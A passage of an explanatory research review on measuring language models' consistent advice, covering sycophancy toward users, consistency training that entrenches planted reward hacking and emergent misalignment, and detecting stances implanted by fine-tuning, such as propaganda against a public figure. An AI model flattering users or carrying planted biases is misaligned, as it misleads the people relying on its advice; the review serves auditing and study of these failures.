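Bhalla and Gligorić had more success asking models to consider the opposite opinion. Their prompt contained ten worked examples, each with five steps: identify what the user suggests, consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, give an answer that ignores the user's view, and then decide. On the debate questions, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score at the highest level of certainty from 1.40 to 0.02. The prompt worked less well on Gemma 3 4B, which still scored 0.37, and it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user, to −0.37.

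A long prompt of this kind could also change the advice for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. It is a useful check on the neutral baseline, but it doesn't show what the model tells users who send an ordinary message.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning also reduces sycophancy in most cases. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded six models' answers to neutral questions, then repeated the questions with a different answer attributed to either the user or a Stanford professor. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 51% of its correct answers for the user's suggestion when it answered directly, but 25% when it reasoned first. With the professor's suggestion, reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 84% to 21%. But reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate with the user's suggestion from 8% to 17%.

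The remaining sycophancy was harder to see. In the three open-weight models, the reasoning was similar in length, sentence structure and sentiment with or without the suggestion. On questions with a right answer, the reasoning often pointed to one option and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. On questions without a right answer, it often listed the advantages of the suggested option but not its drawbacks. All six models are now old, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

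A sycophantic "yes" to the job question could therefore look well argued. It might discuss independence and the chance to learn but never mention that six months of savings is thin, and a reader who saw only that response might not notice the omission. Investigators should compare the reasons given under each framing as well as the advice. They can detect the omission if the warning about savings appears in most responses to the user who wants to stay but in few responses to the user who wants to leave.

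### When the user's view is evidence

A shift towards the user can be reasonable rather than sycophantic. A professor's suggestion is some evidence about a factual question, and a model that isn't sure of its answer should give it some weight. A user who says "Everyone I've asked thinks I should leave" is reporting the views of people who may know things the prompt leaves out. Advice also depends on what a person wants, and longing to run a business is a reason to leave a steady job. Some of the 0.55 shift in the job example could be reasonable for these reasons.

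Bhalla and Gligorić used opinions such as "It is certainly the case", which contain no argument or new facts. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidence for or against the debate claims, along with their reasoning prompt. It still responded to the evidence, although its sycophancy score was near zero. This check matters because a model that ignored everything the user wrote would also score zero.

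For the job question, an investigator can vary the user's opinion and the evidence separately. Suppose the user adds in some prompts that an investor has agreed to cover a year of living costs. The table gives invented shares of "yes" answers.

| User's opinion | No new fact | Investor covers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Stay | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The user's opinion changes the share by 0.55 without an investor and 0.40 with one, an average of 0.475. The investor changes it by 0.30 for the user who wants to leave and 0.45 for the user who wants to stay, an average of 0.375. A good correction would reduce the effect of the opinion and preserve the effect of the investor.

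This design doesn't separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to the user's preferences. To separate them, every prompt could state the same preference, such as "I'd enjoy running the business", and then attribute an opinion about leaving either to the user or to a brother who knows the user's finances equally well. If the advice shifts more when the opinion is the user's, the difference is probably deference to the person asking.

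### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer could also try to remove the shift through training. In bias-augmented consistency training, a model first answers a prompt that gives no hint of the user's opinion. The developer then trains it to give the same answer when the prompt includes that opinion. This is one of several kinds of consistency training, which use a model's own responses or internal activations, so people don't need to supply correct answers.

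Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether such training can strengthen bad behaviour. They compared seven methods:

- **Self-confidence** draws three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- **Diverse decoding** generates responses in several ways and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- **Multi-view consistency** requests an answer in three formats and keeps it only if the standard version agrees with at least one other.
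- **Self-refinement** has the model improve its own draft.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model score its own response and adds the score to the training text.
- **Bias-augmented consistency training** matches the answers to prompts with and without a biasing cue.
- **Activation consistency training** uses the same pairs of prompts but matches the model's internal values.

The first three resemble rules for choosing among samples, since they favour confident, highly ranked or agreeing responses.

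Africa and Mani first trained open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice), reliance on spurious correlations (misleading patterns in the training data), and sycophancy. To train sycophancy, they used examples in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. They then measured how often the model also confirmed wrong answers.

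They then applied the consistency methods and measured each failure again. The table shows how often it became less common.

| Planted failure | Runs | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Spurious correlations | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, although these four counts add up to 682. With either total, the contrast between sycophancy and the other failures is large. Self-refinement raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 7.8 percentage points, self-rewarding by 6.0 and activation consistency training by 18.8. Bias-augmented consistency training raised it by 10.0 points on average, but its results varied so much that chance could explain why the rate rose rather than fell.

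Africa and Mani also trained models on their own single most probable responses, without selecting or revising anything. This lowered the sycophancy rate by 0.7 points, which suggests that selection or revision caused the increase under self-refinement. But the only significant paired difference they report is for multi-view consistency, so the evidence for this explanation is limited.

They also prove a result about selection. Suppose a rule draws $k$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If responses with higher scores are more likely to be sycophantic, selection increases sycophancy, and a larger $k$ increases it further. In an extreme case where every sycophantic response outscores every other response, the selected response is sycophantic with probability

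$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is the ordinary rate. With $p = 0.25$ and $k = 8$, that is 90%. The proof doesn't involve training, so it also applies to someone who picks one of several responses at inference (when the model is in use).

In the experiments, the link between scores and misbehaviour was mostly weak. For reward hacking in one model, training on a single response worked about as well as selecting from up to 16. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effects to differences between the training texts and the model's usual output. This doesn't fit easily with their claim that selection drives the increase in sycophancy, and they didn't vary the number of candidates in the sycophancy experiments.

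They suggest that sycophancy grows because it is a stable pattern of behaviour, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. Their evidence is that training texts from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison between model sizes doesn't show that one model's sycophancy stays the same across samples or wordings.

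The experiments test consistency training, so they don't show that combining 20 responses at inference increases sycophancy. The effect also depended on the starting model. Among the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to the models people use, the average change was −0.2 points.

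Earlier work on ordinary models gave more encouraging results. Pres and colleagues cite several studies that train models to ignore biasing cues, as well as Africa and Mani's warning that such training can amplify sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues, who developed activation consistency training, started with ordinary models that usually gave non-sycophantic answers to clean prompts, so training the models to match those answers reinforced good behaviour. The models with planted sycophancy often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the same approach could reinforce their sycophancy.

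This explanation is plausible, and it makes the choice of baseline as important for training as for measurement. If a model's neutral answer to the job question already favours what the user hopes to hear, training the model to give that answer under every framing would remove the 0.55 shift but keep the bias. A developer should test the neutral answers for this bias before training, for example with third-person accounts and obviously bad plans.

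## Testing whether the recovered intent is real

Suppose an investigator has labelled the responses, allowed for length, tone and sycophancy, and concluded that the model usually tells a user with six months of savings not to leave their job yet. Four tests can help show whether this conclusion describes the model or only the way the investigator measured it. The weakest is to compare two halves of the same sample. Two stronger tests are to ask the question in other formats and to predict the model's answers in new situations. The strongest is to give a model a known stance and check whether the method recovers it.

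### Agreement between two halves of the sample

The investigator splits the responses at random into two halves, analyses each separately and compares the results. If the halves yield different advice, the sample is too small or the model's advice varies too much to support a conclusion.

With 20 responses, the halves can easily disagree. If the true rates are 65% for "not yet" and 25% and 10% for the other two answers, "not yet" leads in both halves only about 79% of the time. The difference between the two "not yet" shares has a standard error of 0.21, so 8 of 10 in one half and 5 of 10 in the other would not be unusual.

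If a result passes this test, chance is unlikely to explain it. Anything that affects both halves, such as loaded wording or a labelling mistake, could still explain it. A program that labelled every response "not yet" would pass perfectly. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* of a scoring method that would be completely robust but meaningless because it assigned equal probability to every option for every question.

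A stricter version puts different wordings in each half. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which repeating the same questions helped little. Going from 1 to 20 repeats of each question raised a reliability coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Bias and variance

Two halves of a sample can reveal variance but not bias. To see the difference, score each response 1 for "not yet" and 0 for anything else. If $p$ is the probability of "not yet" and $t$ is the score the model should get, the average squared error is

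$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x - t)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{(p - t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

With $p = 0.65$, the result depends on which answer counts as right:

| Target | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not yet" | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Anything else | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 35% |

The variance is the same in both rows because it depends only on how much the responses differ from one another. The bias depends on the target, which can't be determined from the responses. A behavioural specification might set a target, for example by requiring the model to recommend waiting. Without one, we can measure only the variance of open-ended advice.

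In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how AI systems fail. A model whose errors are mostly bias repeats the same mistake, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, while one whose errors are mostly variance makes different mistakes each time. They drew at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions.

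The variance share of the error rose as models reasoned for longer, partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. But even among responses to the same question, those with longer-than-median reasoning had a higher variance share than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. Longer reasoning may not be the cause, since giving most of the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the variance share.

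In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower variance share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance.

The variance share describes the errors a model makes, not how often it makes them, so a model with a high share isn't necessarily erratic overall. In the two-answer example, the share equals the probability of the target answer, so a model that is right 99% of the time has a variance share of 99%. The study's main results use a logarithmic measure of error, for which this equality doesn't hold exactly, but the share is interpreted the same way.

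When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same.

For safety questions without answer options, they had no target, so they reported only the variance of the answers' embeddings. This variance also rose with longer reasoning, but embeddings reflect wording as well as content, so some of the rise may be stylistic.

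They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is strongest for tasks with clear right answers. They say these tasks had no meaningful gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted, and they expect bias to dominate where such a gap exists.

### Agreement across question formats

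The second test changes the answer format. For the job question, the investigator could ask for open-ended advice, then ask the model to rate "stay for now" and "leave now" separately, and then make it choose between them. If the model favors "stay for now" in all three formats, the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on 35 configurations of open-weight models. Each received the same 5,144 situations from four collections, covering everyday dilemmas, moral choices and conflicts about AI. The model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer.

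Only 17 configurations gave enough usable output to compare ratings with choices. In all 17, the higher-rated response was chosen more often than chance in every collection. The median rate was about 73%, against 50% for chance. In 10 of the 17, the relation met all the criteria for significance, coverage and consistency across collections.

The link to free answers was weaker. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, by how strongly each model expressed them in each format. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. It was only 0.04 between a standard values questionnaire and free answers.

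In one situation, for example, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, then preferred a different response in all eight pairwise comparisons. Its own answer focused on legal options and safety.

Some of the weakening may come from how free text was scored. The main scoring program found no values in 47% of the free answers, while another found several values in 96% of them. No configuration met the study's coverage standard for comparing values across formats, so the study neither establishes nor rules out a shared value profile. It also drew only one response per prompt, at temperature zero, so it can't show how much responses vary within each format.

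In a later, seemingly more encouraging comparison, models in all 17 eligible configurations preferred their own earlier answers to the ready-made ones. But a model's own answer differs from the others in style as well as content, so this preference could partly be for familiar phrasing. The order of the options also affected choices in all 18 configurations eligible for that check, which is a good reason to present every pair in both orders.

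Shen and colleagues compared three ways of reading a model's values from survey questions: the probability of each option's label, the probability of the full option, and the text the model generates. All three shifted when the prompt style or option labels changed. The values also correlated only weakly with the model's ratings of related actions, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 according to Didenko and colleagues. For example, one question asked how important family is, and a matching scenario asked the model to rate taking in elderly parents or finding them a care home.

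Passing a format test does not rule out influences that all the formats share. For example, if the prompt hints that the user wants to leave, the hint can affect ratings, choices and free advice. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the advice may have changed or one of the formats may measure it badly. Free advice should carry the most weight in an account of what users are told, because it is what they receive.

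### Predicting choices in new situations

An account of a model's intent should also predict how the model responds to new prompts. If the model answers "not yet" because six months of savings is too little, it should give that answer more often to a user with three months of savings and less often to one with two years. The investigator should write down these predictions before sampling the new responses.

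Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested prediction with choices between two options. In one theme, the options were drugs described as low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on everything. The researchers fitted a simple equation to each model's choices on 400 problems:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{choose A}) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

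Here $d_f$ is A's advantage over B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight on that attribute inferred from the model's choices. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. For any new problem, the equation predicts a choice and shows which attribute contributed most to it.

On 100 new problems, the equation predicted 80.4% of choices, averaged over three themes and eight model settings. This is close to the maximum of about 84% for any predictor that knows only the attributes. The maximum is below 100% because the models were inconsistent. Two choices on the same problem, made in repeated samples or with the options and attributes in a different order, agreed only 73.3% of the time.

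The models' explanations were less reliable. The attribute they named as most important matched the one identified by the equation in 61.0% of cases. In a follow-up analysis, the two disagreed in 42% of the cases where the leading attributes were nearly tied, but in only 11% of the cases with the clearest leader.

To help determine which account was more accurate, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the stated attribute differed from the one identified by the equation, and removed each attribute in turn. Removing the equation's attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. So the stated reason often had some influence, but past choices were a better guide to what drove the decision. In the job example, an investigator could test whether savings matter by changing the savings figure, instead of relying on the sentence "six months is thin".

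The study also shows why agreement between halves is a weak test. In a second method, the model scored how decisive each attribute was, and the researchers added up the scores to get a choice. These choices were more reproducible than the model's direct choices (83.8% agreement versus 73.3%), but their most common answer matched the equation's prediction less often (73.8% versus 87.0%).

Passing a prediction test shows that the account captures a regularity in the model's behaviour. The newer the test situations, the more broadly the test shows that regularity to hold. Freedman and Toni drew their test problems from the same artificial set as the training problems, so success there is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. A biased account can also predict well if the same bias affects the new situations.

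### Moving the question into another task

A harder version of the prediction test keeps the question the same but changes the task around it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same pairwise choices both with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

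In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the task significantly altered their choices in 37% of comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model used to test other influences, changing the task also had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did in 10% and changing the temperature did in 5%. About 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, so temperature had no clear effect.

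The second experiment compared 50 outcomes, including saving lives, receiving money and changes to the AI itself. The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equivalent to a life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

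The figure of 2.47 probably exaggerates the typical change, because it compares the two most extreme tasks and includes some estimation error. For the median pair, the average shift between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. A model writing a Reddit post may also choose what suits that format. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

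In the job example, "not yet" might be the most common answer when the user asks for advice, and "yes" when the user asks for a motivational video script about the same decision. These are different behaviours, so an investigator shouldn't average them without a reason to treat both tasks as part of one range. The ordinary question isn't a neutral standard either, because in the second experiment the prompt with no stated task was the second most divergent of the five, after the Reddit post.

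### Recovering a planted stance

The tests so far have no known correct answer to compare against. An investigator can supply one by instructing or fine-tuning a model to take a particular stance, then check whether the method recovers that stance while the style varies.

For the job question, the investigator could prepare one version of the model that recommends staying, another that recommends leaving, and a third with no planted stance. Each version would answer in every combination of warm or cold and long or short. Someone who doesn't know which version produced each response should first confirm that the planted advice is there, since a model may not follow the instruction. The method passes if its result tracks the planted stance regardless of style. It should also not report that the third version's warm responses favour leaving merely because they are warm.

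Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) used nearly this design in *Propaganda AI*. They fine-tuned four models on 100 question-and-answer pairs that were negative about one public figure and 100 pairs on other topics with mixed sentiment. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B then gave negative answers to 88% of questions about the figure, and the other three models gave negative answers to 73% to 81%.

The researchers' audit program, RAVEN, looks for answers that are unusually uniform and differ from those of other models. It flagged between 71.4% and 100% of the test prompts about the figure, depending on the model, and its scores stayed low for models without the planted stance. The number of test prompts may have been small, since 5 out of 7 is 71.4%.

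However, the style of the responses changed along with the stance. About 92% of the answers about the figure opened negatively, and about 87% used phrases such as "supposedly influential". A program that detected only a negative tone could have done well on this test. Min and colleagues didn't vary style independently of stance, so their result doesn't show that the method can separate stance from tone. Africa and Mani also planted behaviours in models, but they studied whether consistency training strengthened those behaviours, not whether a method could recover them.

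Passing a full test would show that a method can find a stance like the planted one and that the tested styles don't distort its results, but not that an ordinary model has such a stance. Natural stances may be weaker or more conditional than planted ones, so the investigator should include versions of the model that give the planted advice only 60% or 70% of the time.

### Stable dispositions or none

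The evidence on formats and tasks has two plausible readings. The first is that models have stable dispositions and current methods measure them badly. Didenko and colleagues found some support for this when they gave 20 models scenarios with two legitimate options and scored how often each model chose one side of a cultural divide. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature largely preserved the ranking of the models, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. The 0.96 correlation across tasks and the consistent link between ratings and choices also fit this reading.

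On the second reading, a model has no single disposition. Trhlik and colleagues describe its preferences as a family of stances that depend on the context. Their best evidence is that the preferences changed systematically, in ways random measurement error wouldn't produce. For example, all five models shifted towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script.

A stable ranking of models is limited evidence for the first reading. If a change of role makes every model 20 points more likely to recommend leaving a job, the ranking stays the same even though every model's advice has changed. Systematic shifts are not decisive evidence for the second reading, because they could come from errors in the measuring method. Broad priorities look fairly stable, and finer ones much less so. For instance, a model may reliably rank saving a life above receiving money without having a fixed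 price for a life. For advice on a close decision, such as whether to leave a job, it seems safer to expect some dependence on context and to test for it.

One can also argue that a sampled choice reveals no preference. An agent that preferred one action would take it every time rather than draw at random from weighted options. If the model says "yes" in one response and "not yet" in the next, the random draw explains the difference. An observer can always invent a preference afterwards by assigning the highest value to whatever the model did.

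The argument is convincing for a single response but less so for many, because the probability of each answer is a property of the model. We can use a 65% rate of "not yet" to predict future responses, whether or not we call it a preference.

Some researchers go further and treat the varied choices as noise around a stable preference. The Thurstone model, which Trhlik and colleagues used, gives each option an average value $\mu$ and an amount of noise $\sigma$:

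$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If "not yet" wins 65% of the time, its average value is about 0.39 units of combined noise higher than the alternative's. But the same 65% would come from a model that had no underlying values and simply produced "not yet" at that rate. Responses to one prompt can't distinguish these explanations. A stable preference would gain support if the estimated values also predicted the model's choices in other tasks and formats. Either way, the model's consistent intent is the same.

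### Judges that share mistakes

Investigators often use several language models to label responses, and agreement among these judges can look like stronger evidence than it is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this problem on pairs of responses with trusted labels. Their main set of ten judges was five open-weight models, each given two kinds of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so by the formula for effective sample size, the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

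More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a second dataset, about safety, their average accuracy was 71% and their majority vote scored 68%, so voting didn't help.

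Ignoring shared errors can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category of questions and tested whether the judges favoured one set of responses. In 28% of these samples, the preference was significant when the test treated every judge's vote as independent, but not when it treated each pair as one observation. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

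Their remedy begins with a small set of examples with trusted labels, which the investigator uses to estimate each judge's accuracy, find mistakes the judges share, and choose a voting rule before applying it to new data. The statistical test should count items instead of votes. In the job example, three judges who label 20 responses produce 60 labels, but the sample still contains only 20 responses. If all three mistake an enthusiastic "not yet" for a "yes", their agreement makes the error harder to notice. Mixing judges from different providers didn't solve the problem in this study, so an investigator still needs some labels from people.

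### Uniform answers as a warning sign

Unusually consistent content can be a sign that someone has implanted a behaviour. Min and colleagues built RAVEN to find cases where a model gives the same answer every time while other models answer differently. For each prompt, the program draws six responses, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. It flags a prompt when the entropy is at most 0.3, at least 60% of the other models give a different answer, and a score combining the two signals is high enough. All six responses must have the same meaning, since one that differs would raise the entropy to 0.45.

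The program found suspicious patterns in 9 of 12 sensitive topics when applied to five ordinary models. GPT-4o, for example, consistently replied that a cautious, middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while the other models acknowledged trade-offs. Mistral 7B repeatedly replied that there were no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines.

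Min and colleagues intend these flags only as a reason to look further. They say that biases in the training data or the sampling process can produce the same pattern as tampering, so a flag doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. The flagged model may also be right and the others wrong. Agreement in six responses is weak evidence of uniformity, since a model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it six times in a row 53% of the time. Instruction-tuned models are also often unanimous for ordinary reasons, as in the earlier survey experiment with personas.

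Another test is whether the behaviour depends on a particular subject. Suppose the model answers "yes" in 25% of responses when the user wants to start a business, but in 95% when the business is a franchise of one named company. The investigator can compare this with the rates for franchises that have the same costs and risks but different names. If only one name raises the rate, the model favours that company.

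The recommendation would still count as consistent intent for prompts about that company, whatever its cause. Finding out whether someone put it there on purpose would take other evidence, such as the training data or the records of any fine-tuning.
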